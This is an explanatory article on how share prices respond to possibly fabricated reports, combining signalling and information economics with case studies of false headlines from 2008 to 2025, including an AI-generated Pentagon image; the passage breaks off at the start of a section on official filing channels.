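# How markets price information when real and fabricated signals look alike

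## How a price responds to a report that may be false

The price of a share depends on what people know about the company, and most of what they know reaches them second-hand. Traders often buy or sell on headlines, company announcements, photographs and online posts before they have seen any proof. Economists call each of these a signal, meaning something people can observe and use to infer something they can't. Employers likewise use cover letters to guess how applicants will work, and subscribers rely on a newspaper's name to judge stories they can't check.

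Forgers exploit people's reliance on signals. Fabricated signals are not new, but software that writes fluent text and makes convincing pictures has greatly reduced the cost of producing them, and readers often cannot identify them by looking. Investors, employers and newspaper buyers therefore have to allow for the chance that a signal is false. Economists have studied how to do this since about 1970, mostly with tools developed for problems unrelated to computers, such as the sale of used cars.

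### Authentic and true

A report is authentic if the source it names made it and nobody has altered it since. It is true if what it states is correct. A company that publishes inflated earnings under its own letterhead has issued a report that is authentic but false. A forged memo about a takeover can turn out to be true if the two companies happen to be in talks.

Genuine newspaper stories can also carry rumours that don't come true. In September 1993 the *Seattle Times* ran a front-page story asking whether General Electric could buy Boeing, the city's aircraft maker. Ahern and Sosyura, in *Rumor Has It*, a study of merger rumours in the business press, recount that the newspaper box outside one reader's workplace sold out that day. General Electric never made a bid. Confirming that the story came from the *Seattle Times* would not have told a reader whether General Electric would bid.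 People can also mistake authentic evidence for a forgery, and someone embarrassed by the evidence may benefit from their doubt (the "liar's dividend").

### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose a report would raise a company's value by a proportion D if it were true. Traders cannot check it yet, and they give it a probability q, the credence, of being true. Suppose also that a false report carries no information, so the company's value does not change if the report is false. If the share price was 100 before the report, the share is now worth 100 × (1 + D) with probability q and 100 with probability 1 − q. Its expected value is 100 × (1 + q × D), so traders who care only about expected value will raise the price by a proportion q × D.

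Suppose a report would raise a price of 100 by 10% if true, and that 90 of every 100 such reports are genuine and accurate while the other 10 are fake. Credence in the report is then 0.9, so the price jumps 9%, to 109. When the facts come out, the price rises to 110 if the report was genuine and drops to 100 if it was fake. A drop back towards the earlier level is called a reversal. A trader who buys after every such report breaks even, because 90 gains of one point cancel 10 losses of nine points.

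If the number of fake reports quadruples to 40 while the number of genuine reports stays at 90, credence in a report falls to 90/130, or 0.69. Shares in a company with real good news then rise by 6.9% instead of the 10% the news warrants, and a shareholder who sells before the news is confirmed gives up the other 3.1 percentage points.

| Fakes per 90 genuine reports | Credence q | First jump | Later move if genuine | Later move if fake |
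|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +10.0 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 0.90 | +9.0 | +1.0 | −9.0 |
| 40 | 0.69 | +6.9 | +3.1 | −6.9 |
| 90 | 0.50 | +5.0 | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| 360 | 0.20 | +2.0 | +8.0 | −2.0 |

*All moves are in points, with the old price at 100.*

As fakes become more common, each one moves the price less, but the price also underreacts more to genuine reports. The average distance between the first price and the right one is 2 × q × (1 − q) × D, which is 1.8 points at a credence of 0.9 and 4.3 points at 0.69. It peaks at 5 points when credence is 0.5, then shrinks as credence falls further, because hardly anyone trades on a kind of report that is nearly always false. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of social-media sentiment. In that model, noise in a public signal affects prices in proportion to the weight that traders rationally give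 the signal. If traders also find it hard to bet on a fall, the noise leads to overpricing, which is worst when the signal is moderately precise and lasts until the next earnings announcement.

The formula q × D leaves out the discount that cautious traders will want for risk and the possibility that the price already reflected some of the news before the report. Most importantly, q is a belief, and it can be wrong.

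Merger rumours allow a rough check because we can later see whether a bid followed. Ahern and Sosyura collected 501 rumours that newspapers published from 2000 through 2011 and counted a rumour as accurate if the target received a public bid within a year. One third were accurate. Shareholders of takeover targets usually gain 15–20%, so q × D is between 5% and 6.7%. The targets' shares rose 6.7% on the day of an accurate rumour and 3.0% on the day of an inaccurate one, or about 4.2% overall, and the average target then lost 1.4% over the next ten days. The overall rise is about the right size, but the comparison is crude because some rumours had reached traders before the newspapers printed them, and rumour targets are larger and better known than targets in general.

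Traders could evidently tell some true rumours from false ones, since the true ones moved prices more than twice as far. But prices did not fully reflect several clues to a rumour's accuracy. Rumours came true more often when the article mentioned a takeover price or described talks at an advanced stage, and less often when the writer used words like "maybe" and "appears". Older reporters and specialists in the target's industry were also more accurate. The price reversal suggests that buyers believed the average rumour a little too readily.

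### How many fakes to expect

So far the number of fakes has been a given. The condition that follows is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published model. A forger buys shares worth S, releases a false report and sells after the jump, for a gain of q × D × S. Against that stand the cost K of making a convincing fake and the expected penalty F, meaning the punishment multiplied by the chance that investigators catch the forger. While the gain exceeds the cost, more people try. Each new fake lowers q for everybody, and the gain shrinks. Fakes stop multiplying when

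q × D × S = K + F.

Suppose a report that everyone believes moves the price by D = 10%, and a forger holds a position of S = $1 million, so a fully believed fake earns $100,000. If a fake costs $50,000 to produce and the expected penalty is $40,000, forgers stop entering when credence q falls to 0.9, which means 10 fakes for every 90 genuine reports. If new software cuts the production cost to $29,000, entry stops at q = 0.69, with about 40 fakes, so a 42% cut quadruples the number of fakes. If production were free, the penalty alone would keep credence at 0.4. There would then be 135 fakes for every 90 genuine reports, and real good news worth 10% would move the price by 4%. Borrowing has a similar effect, because forgers who can double S at the same cost and risk will keep entering until credence is half as high.

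This overstates the danger when traders can wait. Suppose enough of them wait for confirmation that the forger sells only three quarters of the shares before the truth comes out. With the cheaper software, forgers then stop entering at q = 0.92, with about 8 fakes, fewer than before the software arrived. If the forger can sell only two thirds, the scheme loses money even when everyone believes the report.

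*A theory of financial media* (Goldman, Martel and Schneemeier, 2022) includes a similar balance in a full market model, where the forger is a company insider. A manager with bad news announces good news with probability m, weighing the higher share price against the consequences of exposure and the risk that a journalist will pass over a doctored announcement. Good and bad news are equally likely initially, so a good announcement, taken by itself, has a 1/(1 + m) probability of being true. If managers with bad news lie a quarter of the time, that probability is 0.8. Readers who suspect manipulation trade less on the report. Prices are right on average, although they can overshoot after good news and then revert.

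In the model, journalists make lying more attractive to managers by bringing more readers to announcements, but prices still become more accurate because journalists choose what is worth reporting. Bad news is more trustworthy than good news in this setting because managers don't invent it. This no longer holds once outsiders can bet on a falling price and forge bad news themselves.

### Who pays for the checking

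Waiting helps only if somebody checks the report, and checking costs money. Trading profits can provide that money, as the table above shows. A trader who learns the truth before the rest can buy after genuine reports and sell after fakes, earning on average the gap between the first price and the right one. Before trading costs, that is $18,000 per report on a $1 million position when credence is 0.9. If a flood of fakes lowers credence to 0.69, the profit rises to about $43,000.

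Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explained why the reward for gathering information can never vanish. In their model, some traders pay an amount c to observe part of what will determine an asset's return, and others watch only the price. Informed traders buy on good news, which raises the price and lets the others infer the news. If the price revealed everything the informed traders knew, each of them could stop paying and do just as well by watching it. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no news and paying would be worthwhile again. An equilibrium exists only because random changes in the supply of shares hide some of the information in the price, so that those who pay keep some advantage. Grossman and Stiglitz called this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

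They also derived how informative the price will be:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and what the informed traders know, a is the traders' risk aversion, c is the cost of verifying the report, and n is the ratio of the part of the return that traders can pay to learn to the part that nobody can foresee. With n = 1 and a × c = 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. If c doubles, ρ² falls to 0.78, so the price reflects the informed traders' knowledge less closely when verification costs more.

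More noise makes the price less informative at first, but it also raises the return to being informed, so more traders pay for information. In the model, the two effects cancel exactly. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect markets to cope with a surge in fabricated reports, but it doesn't prove that they will. The model's noise is random, whereas a forger would study the people who check reports and adapt to them.

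### Lemons, costly signals and cheap talk

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows what can happen to a market when buyers cannot check quality. In its example, used-car buyers know what share of the cars is good but not which ones, so good cars and lemons (bad cars) sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on offer then falls, and buyers offer less.

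In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, sellers value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. The same happens at every other price, and nothing sells. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty in general includes the honest business it drives away, as well as what the cheats take. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded that year's economics prize to Akerlof, Spence and Stiglitz, described the article as probably the most important single work in the economics of information.

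The market for news is unlikely to collapse completely, as a used-car market can, because the truth about a takeover usually comes out within months, sometimes within minutes, and a listed company must keep publishing its accounts even if readers distrust them. The lemons problem is more serious for people who can choose whether to pay to produce something genuine, such as a newspaper deciding whether to fund an investigation that readers will value no more than any other story. Akerlof listed guarantees, licences and brand names as institutions that counter this problem. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again.

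The honest seller can also do something that a cheat would find too expensive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed what this requires with an example of two groups of workers, in any proportion. Workers in the first group each produce 1 for an employer, and workers in the second each produce 2. Education adds nothing to output, but the second group learns more easily, so an amount y of it costs them y/2 and costs the first group y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. If y* = 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he does better to take the wage of 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, so he studies. The employer's belief that only the more productive workers will reach y* is therefore correct, as it is for any y* between 1 and 2.

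Education works as a signal only because it costs the less productive group more. If that group could also study at a cost of y/2, they too would net 1.25, everyone would study, and the employer could not use education to tell the groups apart. Spence added that cost plays this role because job seekers appear in the market too seldom to earn a reputation for truthfulness. A firm that sends signals every week can earn one.

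At the far end are signals that take no money or effort to send, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender who uses such signals to influence a receiver whose interests differ somewhat from the sender's. The sender can credibly report only a coarse range in which the truth lies, and the ranges can be finer the closer the two sides' interests are. In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender would like the receiver to act as if it were 0.1 higher. The receiver would not believe a precise figure, because the sender would have reason to inflate it. The sender can credibly convey only whether the number lies above or below 0.3. If the gap is 0.25 or more, the sender can convey nothing.

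Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, connected Spence's model with Crawford and Sobel's. He let the sender use both cheap talk and messages that are costly to falsify, and found that as the cost of misreporting becomes small, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. So as fabrication gets easier, a signal moves from Spence's model towards Crawford and Sobel's, where belief depends on what the sender stands to gain. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later paper by Kartik, contrasts both with a third tradition, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In that tradition, silence can itself be bad news, an argument known as unravelling.

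### How an event study measures the damage

To measure a false report's effect on a price, researchers need to know what the price would have done without it, which they usually estimate with an event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the procedure and traces it back to a 1933 paper on stock splits.

1. Define the event and the event window, the period over which to watch the price. With daily data this normally includes the day after the event, in case the news came out after the exchange had closed.
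2. Choose an earlier estimation window, for example the 120 trading days before the event window, and fit the stock's usual relation to the market over it: R = α + β × Rm, where R is the stock's return and Rm the market's.
3. Use that relation to work out the return to expect on the event day, and subtract it from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return. If a stock with α = 0 and β = 1.2 gains 8% on a day when the market gains 1%, its abnormal return is 8 − 1.2 = 6.8%.
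4. Add up the abnormal returns over the days of the window to get the cumulative abnormal return. After a fake, a cumulative return that goes back to zero means a complete reversal.
5. Average over many similar events, and compare the average with its standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically make it vary.

MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 Dow Jones companies. When earnings beat the forecast by more than 2.5%, the average abnormal return on the day was 0.965%, more than nine times its standard error. When earnings fell short by more than 2.5%, it was −0.679%. The good-news stocks had already gained about 1% in the previous twenty days, so investors had partly anticipated the news. To detect a loss of trust, a researcher can compare averages like these before and after a fraud is discovered. If the discovery changes how prices react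 to genuine news, that change is a spillover.

The method struggles with single events, and many fakes are single events. If a stock's abnormal return normally varies by 2% a day, a test on one event will detect a true effect of 2% only 17% of the time; with twenty events it succeeds 99% of the time. Shorter windows help. Spread evenly over the 390 minutes of a New York trading day, a daily variation of 2% amounts to about 0.2% in five minutes, so a sudden 1% move just after a headline stands out. (MacKinlay himself was unsure in 1997 that intervals below a day were worth the complications.)

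Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, find that event studies are reliable over short windows when the timing of events is random, but mislead over long horizons and in turbulent markets. Over long horizons, small errors in β accumulate, so an error of 0.1 produces a spurious effect of about 1.8% over three years. For turbulent markets, they re-examined a well-known study of firms with political connections during the 2008 crisis, when the market moved more than 6% on several of the event days. The large effect disappeared when they replaced the usual relation to the market with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other stocks that had tracked the connected firms beforehand.

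The price response to fabricated news is harder to measure because forgers choose when to release it, and a nervous market may well suit them. If a false headline moves the whole market, subtracting the market's return would also subtract the headline's effect, so researchers have to compare the price with its level a few minutes earlier.

### Three expectations

These tools give three predictions that we can test against real episodes. The first is that a price moved by a false report should return to its old level about as fast as somebody can check the report, because exposing a fake is profitable. If the price stayed away from that level for weeks, that would count against the prediction.

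Doubt should also spread to genuine news. Each exposed fake lowers q for reports of the same kind, so the abnormal returns on genuine ones should shrink. The size of this effect depends on which reports traders group together. If they can distinguish between sources, as they partly did with merger rumours, the doubt should be limited to the source of the fake.

Finally, authentication or reputation should restore belief, but in different ways. Suppose 90% of reports are authentic, 95% of the authentic ones are true, and all forgeries are false. A reader's credence in a report is then 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A perfect test of origin would raise it to 0.95 for reports that pass, but no further, because the remaining 5% are false statements by the real source. A source that expects to lose income if readers catch it lying has a reason to reduce that 5%. A test of origin would not have helped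 with the 501 merger rumours, because newspapers had printed all of them, yet two thirds did not come true within the year.

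## False headlines that moved whole markets: 2008 to 2025

Four episodes show how quickly prices recover from a false report. Economists and journalists have reconstructed most of them almost to the minute. In 2008 a six-year-old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced as news. In 2013 hackers posted a false message from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and in 2023 an AI-made picture falsely showed an explosion at the Pentagon. A false headline about a pause in American tariffs followed in 2025. The United story affected one company and its rivals, while the other three moved the whole market.

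### United Airlines, 8 September 2008

United's parent company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002 and emerged in 2006. The *Chicago Tribune*'s report of the filing stayed in an online archive that the paper shared with the *Sun-Sentinel* in Florida. According to *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?* (Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper, 2012), somebody opened the article on the *Sun-Sentinel* site at about 1 a.m. on Sunday 7 September 2008. Traffic was so low at that hour that this one visit probably put it on the list of most-viewed business stories. Google's indexing program found it there 37 minutes later and classified it as new because the page had no proper date line.

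The next morning a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, a Florida investment newsletter, searched the web for recent bankruptcies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008), the reporter saw a September 2008 date and an item about Hurricane Ike on the same page as the story, and took the story for fresh news. The newsletter supplied items to Bloomberg, whose terminals traders around the world use. Most of the times and prices below come from *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009).

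| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:53 | The reporter sends a summary to Bloomberg; United trades at $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to drop steeply |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low of $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals |
| 11:06–11:07 | United denies the story and Nasdaq halts trading, with the shares already back at about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg publishes the denial |
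| 11:29 | Bloomberg publishes its own correction |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes near $11.25 |
| 16:00 | The shares close at $10.92, 11.2% below Friday's close of $12.30 |

United's shares fell 76% from Friday's close to the low. Marshall and colleagues calculate a 73% fall, using Monday's opening price and a low of $3.25. The low came three minutes before the Bloomberg News headline, so the first sellers must have reacted to the summary or to the falling price. The shares had also recovered more than half of the loss before Nasdaq stopped trading. Any reader who opened the article could have spotted the mistake, since it mentioned a United share price of 97 cents.

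### The Associated Press, 23 April 2013

At 13:07:50 New York time on 23 April 2013, a message on the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account reported two explosions in the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers, later claimed responsibility. The account was real but AP had not written the message, so checking the account name would not have revealed that the message was fake.

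Baldauf and Mollner (2016) timed the reaction in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, using records from the Toronto Stock Exchange. A fund traded there that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost 0.95% in just over two minutes. At 13:10:02 an AP reporter tweeted that hackers had taken over the AP's account, and a correspondent inside the White House backed this up four seconds later. The fund then recovered as fast as it had fallen.

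Estimates of the S&P 500's brief loss in value range from $121 billion, in WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues*, to $136.5 billion, a Reuters figure relayed by the broadcaster KQED. Crude oil and bond yields dropped too. Traders did not sell everything, which suggests they treated the message as news of an attack. Of the 2,367 securities in Baldauf and Mollner's data, 489 fell, 219 rose and 1,405 did not move. Bank shares tended to fall and mining shares to rise.

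*Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) argues that a single tweet cannot explain a fall of this size, so traders must also have influenced one another. They may have, but the size of the fall does not prove it. If a real attack on the White House would have cut share prices by 5%, traders who saw a 20% chance that the report was true could have caused a 1% drop. It is harder to determine how much of the selling came from people and how much from trading programs that read the news, because the owners of such programs keep them secret, as *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* acknowledges.

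### The Pentagon picture, 22 May 2023

The third false report was a picture, made with an image generator, of smoke rising beside the Pentagon. Several accounts with verification badges posted it, according to *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), and it was shared thousands of times before officials confirmed that nothing had happened. *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes and Detection* (2024) puts the effect at a fall of about 80 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, within four minutes. The Dow then stood at roughly 33,000, so the fall was about a quarter of one per cent.

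A move that small is hard to tell from ordinary trading. If the index normally varies by 1% a day, it varies by about 0.1% in four minutes, and a four-minute fall of 0.24% will happen by chance about once a day. The AP drop was more than twelve times the normal variation for a period of its length. Only the timing links the 2023 dip to the picture, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) rightly describes the two as coinciding.

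### The tariff headline, 7 April 2025

President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners on 2 April 2025, and the S&P 500 lost more than a tenth of its value over four days. On the evening of Sunday 6 April, the hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman called for a 90-day "time out". The next morning, Brian Kilmeade of Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider one. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide", then talked about the countries that were negotiating.

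Two hours later, a headline misrepresented this answer as an announcement by Hassett that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The times below come from CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), Czopek's PolitiFact fact-check *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025), and The Insider's *U.S. stock market soars, then crashes within 30 minutes*.

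| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 8:30 | Hassett speaks on Fox News |
| 8:33 | The journalist Aaron Rupar posts a clip of the interview on X |
| 9:30 | The market opens lower, then slowly recovers |
| 10:01 | The European Commission publishes an offer to drop duties on American industrial goods |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts the headline |
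| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, copies the headline |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | A CNBC anchor reads the headline on air, and a banner follows within a minute |
| 10:17–10:18 | Share prices peak and turn |
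| 10:19 | Reuters sends out an alert citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | A CNBC correspondent reports that the White House press secretary calls the story "fake news" |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it as well |
| 11:36 | Reuters rewrites its article |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws the article and regrets the error |

Nobody has established who wrote the headline. The owners of both X accounts first named Reuters as their source, but Reuters published after them and was relying on CNBC. Hammer Capital later said trading desks had been sending the headline around since 10:09, which would match when prices began to climb. CNBC admitted it had "aired unconfirmed information in a banner", and its anchors had been searching their screens for an explanation of the rally.

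The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had seen the headline on another account and decided it must be credible "given the market movement". In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders can learn from the price because informed traders move it. On 7 April, buyers who had no better information than those watching the price raised it because of the headline, and others then took the higher price as confirmation of the headline.

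Repetition by several outlets could mislead a trader in much the same way. Suppose a trader thinks a pause headline has a 10% chance of being true, and any one outlet is five times as likely to carry it if it is true as if it is false. Seeing it from one outlet raises the probability to 36%. Seeing it from three outlets that had each checked for themselves would raise it to 93%. But if CNBC had taken the headline from X and Reuters had taken it from CNBC, a trader who saw all three should have stayed at 36%.

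Prices began to fall about 15 minutes before the White House denial. Anybody could easily check the claim by replaying the clip that Rupar had posted at 8:33, and sellers seem not to have waited for an official answer. By 10:40 the market had lost $2.2 trillion of its $2.4 trillion gain, according to The Journal's *How one tweet sent the US stock market on a $2.4 trillion rollercoaster*.

### Six per cent or seven?

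Reports differ on the size of the jump. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that the S&P 500 rose nearly 6%, while Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (*Fortune*), put the rise at over 7%. The Insider reported a 3.7% rise in the Dow.

The figures probably differ because they start at different points. Between them, *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock market jump* (Jones, 2025) and The Journal report that the Dow was down 1,700 points at its worst that morning and up almost 900 at its peak. Since it had previously closed at about 38,300, it climbed from roughly 36,600 to 39,200, or 7.1%. But the market was already recovering before anyone saw the headline, and the Dow had reached 37,234 when the surge began. From there it rose 5.3%. The Insider's 3.7% starts later still, from the first post at 10:11. On these figures,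 more than a quarter of the 5.3% surge came before the first public post that anyone has found.

The S&P 500 figures fit the same pattern. Roberts gives no starting point, but a gain of over 7% would be expected if it was measured from a low earlier in the morning. The Journal measured from just before the headline.

The $2.4 trillion figure, which reached a wide audience through NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs…*, comes from Dow Jones Market Data and covers the ten minutes from 10:08 to 10:18. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth a little over $40 trillion that morning, so the gain was just under 6%. A 7% rise would have added about $3 trillion. The 6% figure better measures the headline's effect, although it may still include some response to the European offer of 10:01.

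### How far traders believed the headline

Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause, again for most countries but not for China. This is a rare chance to estimate how much traders believed a false report, because the jump it caused should equal q × D, and the real pause gives an idea of D.

*Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) reports that the average stock rose about 8.3% on 9 April from the previous day's close. Dividing 6 by 8.3 gives a credence of 0.72. The S&P 500, which gives large companies more weight, rose about 9.5% that day, and using that figure instead gives a credence of 0.63. Both credences are high for an unsourced headline, and about twice the share of the merger rumours Ahern and Sosyura studied that came true.

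The figure is rough, partly because prices on both days already reflected some hope of a pause. If traders put the chance of a pause at p beforehand, a report that raises their estimate to q moves the price by q − p times the full value of a pause, and the real announcement moves it by 1 − p times that value. The ratio of the two jumps is then (q − p)/(1 − p), which is lower than q. With p at 0.2 on both days, a ratio of 0.72 gives a credence q of 0.78. If hopes rose between Monday and Wednesday, the correction can go the other way. With p at 0.1 on Monday and 0.3 on Wednesday, the credence is 0.61. Hopes did change in between, as the Dow opened about 1,300 points higher on Tuesday on talk of trade deals.

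Also, the false headline said only that Trump was considering a pause. On Wednesday he ordered one, kept a 10% tariff on nearly everybody and raised the rate on China to 125%. A trader could have believed the headline completely and still thought Trump had a 30% chance of deciding against a pause. The 0.72 therefore reflects both belief in the report and a guess about what Trump would do next. Finally, the false jump is measured at a peak that lasted a minute or two, and the true one over a whole day. Some buyers at the peak may have been forced to close out bets on a further fall. Hammer Capital's post had predicted such a "squeeze".

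The same calculation works for United, with similar reservations. Shareholders in a bankrupt company usually lose nearly everything. If a new bankruptcy would have taken the shares from $11.85 to about the 97 cents mentioned in the old article, the fall to $3.00 implies that traders gave the story about a 0.8 probability of being true. Some of the fall was panic. Marshall and colleagues found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' quotes widened to 55 times its size ten minutes earlier, so people who insisted on selling at once had to accept very poor prices.

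### Why United stayed down

The AP fall and the tariff jump were over within about half an hour, and the 2023 dip was brief. United's shares recovered most of their loss as soon as people had checked the story, but they still closed the day down 11.2%, although United, Bloomberg and the *Tribune* had all explained the mistake by then. Three days later the shares touched $9.12.

To find out how much of this was due to the false story, Carvalho and colleagues ran an event study that controlled for the S&P 500, an index of the world's airlines and the price of oil, instead of the market alone. They estimated how United's shares moved with each of these using 15-minute data from March to early September 2008. A 1% rise in the S&P 500, for example, went with a rise of about 1.9% in United's shares when the other two stayed the same.

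The shares stayed more than two standard errors below the price predicted by the three benchmarks until the end of the third session. By then two standard errors was roughly 20% of the price, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in forty. The gap averaged 19% over the rest of the week, fell to 1.6% in the seventh session, and was almost zero afterwards.

Carvalho and colleagues looked for an explanation and did not find one. The episode does not seem to have scared away the traders who normally make the shares easy to buy and sell, since quotes were back to normal the next day and trading volume was, if anything, higher than the researchers' model predicted. Nor do investors seem to have lost trust in news about United and begun assuming the worst about each new report. In theory, such mistrust should make prices more volatile and tilt large moves towards losses,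 and neither happened in the following days. A third possibility was the banking crisis, since Lehman Brothers failed a week later and United depended on JPMorgan Chase, which had agreed in July to pay $600 million in advance for frequent-flyer miles. Adding bank shares as a fourth benchmark hardly changed the result. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011), a summary for general readers, left the question unanswered.

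Marshall and colleagues were also puzzled, because they saw nothing to stop people from buying the cheap shares. Yet trading in United over the next five days was 15% lower than before the event, so few investors can have thought the shares were a bargain. Marshall and colleagues found that an index of other airlines was back above its opening level within two hours. Carvalho and colleagues looked at American, Continental, Delta and US Airways separately, and found that each took about a week to return to its predicted price. The slower recovery of the airlines most like United evidently did not show up in the broader index.

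Risk may be part of the explanation, though neither study shows this. A trader who bought the S&P 500 fund just after AP's denial needed to hold it for only a few minutes, during which little else could happen. A trader who bought United at $10.92 to earn the missing 11% could hedge against moves in the market, the airline industry and oil, but not against the risk from United itself, which typically moved the price by 6% a day. That trader would have been down 16% by Thursday. The gap also widened after the correction, when it should have narrowed if people were gradually forgetting the mistake. Some of the gap may have come from investors reassessing an airline that really was losing money.

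Share prices also failed to reverse fully by the close after two older frauds against single companies. In April 1999, a fake Bloomberg page reported a takeover of PairGain Technologies. The shares rose more than 30% and still closed up 10.3% after the hoax was exposed. In August 2000, a fake press release sent shares of Emulex, a technology company, down more than 58%, and they closed down 6.5%. Carvalho and colleagues had expected hoaxes to reverse more completely than honest mistakes because hoaxers eventually reverse their trades.

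A lasting effect is easier to detect in one company's share price than in a whole market. On 7 April 2025 the Dow fell back to 37,319, 85 points, or 0.2%, above its level before the surge. A lasting effect of 0.2% on the S&P 500 would have been worth more than $80 billion, many times the $1.2 billion that United lost at its lowest point, but nobody could have separated it from the effects of that day's other news. As far as anyone can measure, the market-wide shocks reversed. Studies of many events would be needed to tell whether discovering a fake weakens the response to later genuine news.

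### Who lost money

The sums in the newspaper headlines were far larger than what traders lost. The $2.4 trillion is the change in price multiplied by every share, but most shares did not change hands that morning, and their owners' gains lasted only a few minutes. People lost money by trading at the wrong price, and the people on the other side of those trades gained the same amount. To illustrate with an invented volume, suppose one share in a thousand changed hands at a price that was on average 3% too high. Buyers would have overpaid sellers by about $1.3 billion, less than a thousandth of the reported figure.

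Nasdaq refused to cancel the 2008 trades, the Los Angeles Times reported, so the people who sold near the bottom lost out. Someone who sold at $3 got nearly $8 a share less than the closing price. Some sellers may not have been fooled. Marshall and colleagues cite the economist LeRoy's argument that an investor who knows a rumour is false can still benefit from selling, because others will believe it and push the price lower. The strategy depends on timing, and traders moved quickly. *Short‐lived information and order strategies* documents how investors that morning used sweep orders, which take the available shares on several exchanges at once, to exploit information that would soon be worthless.

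Baldauf and Mollner studied how the 2013 episode affected firms that stand ready to buy and sell at posted prices. When news arrives, such a firm must withdraw its old quotes before others trade against them. In the first half-minute after the false message, faster firms had fewer trades made against their quotes than slower ones did, relative to their normal business. After that, the faster firms did more business than usual at the new prices. Their advantage was worth 79 Canadian cents a second, or about $110 per fast firm over the episode. This roughly doubled what a typical firm could earn from the activity in normal times, but it is tiny compared with $136.5 billion.

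Even that result depends on when positions are valued. Baldauf and Mollner valued every position at the price of 13:10:00, two seconds before the first denial, because they wanted to know how firms respond to real news. A slow firm that had bought from panicking sellers showed a loss at that price, but if it kept the shares, it recovered its money a few minutes later.

In 2025, the people who lost money had bought near the top. A buyer at 10:18 on Monday 7 April who sold at 10:40 lost nearly 5%. A buyer who held until the close on 9 April was about 4% ahead, because by then the false headline had, by chance, come true. That gain would not have helped anyone who had borrowed to buy and had to sell on Monday.

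### One AI picture among the four

| Episode | Origin of the false report | Largest move | Time to first denial | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United, 2008 | A genuine article without its date | −76% | 13 minutes | −11% at the close, gone by the seventh session |
| AP, 2013 | A text message from a hacked account | −0.95% (S&P 500 fund) | 2 minutes | Nothing visible |
| Pentagon, 2023 | An AI-made picture | about −0.25% (Dow) | Short, not timed | Nothing visible |
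| Tariffs, 2025 | A distorted quotation | about +6% (S&P 500) | 22 minutes | +0.2% (Dow) |

Only the Pentagon picture needed AI, and it had the smallest effect. The other three false reports took almost no effort to write, although the hackers had to break into an account to post their one-sentence message. The United article was authentic and had been true six years earlier.

A single case cannot show that AI pictures move markets less than text does. The 2023 picture showed a fire outside the Pentagon, which would matter less to company profits than the end of a trade war, and people nearby could look for themselves. The sources also differed. The false reports of 2008, 2013 and 2025 reached traders through Bloomberg, AP's own account and a CNBC broadcast, sources they rely on every day. The verified badges of 2023 were much weaker evidence of who was posting, because Twitter had by then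 begun to sell them to anyone who paid.

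## False statements through official channels

Traders have better reason to believe some channels than an account with a badge that anyone can buy. A firm that makes a public offer for an American listed company files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, which publishes it on its EDGAR database. Regulators and ministers also run their own accounts on X. Readers of these channels rely on somebody having checked who is speaking.

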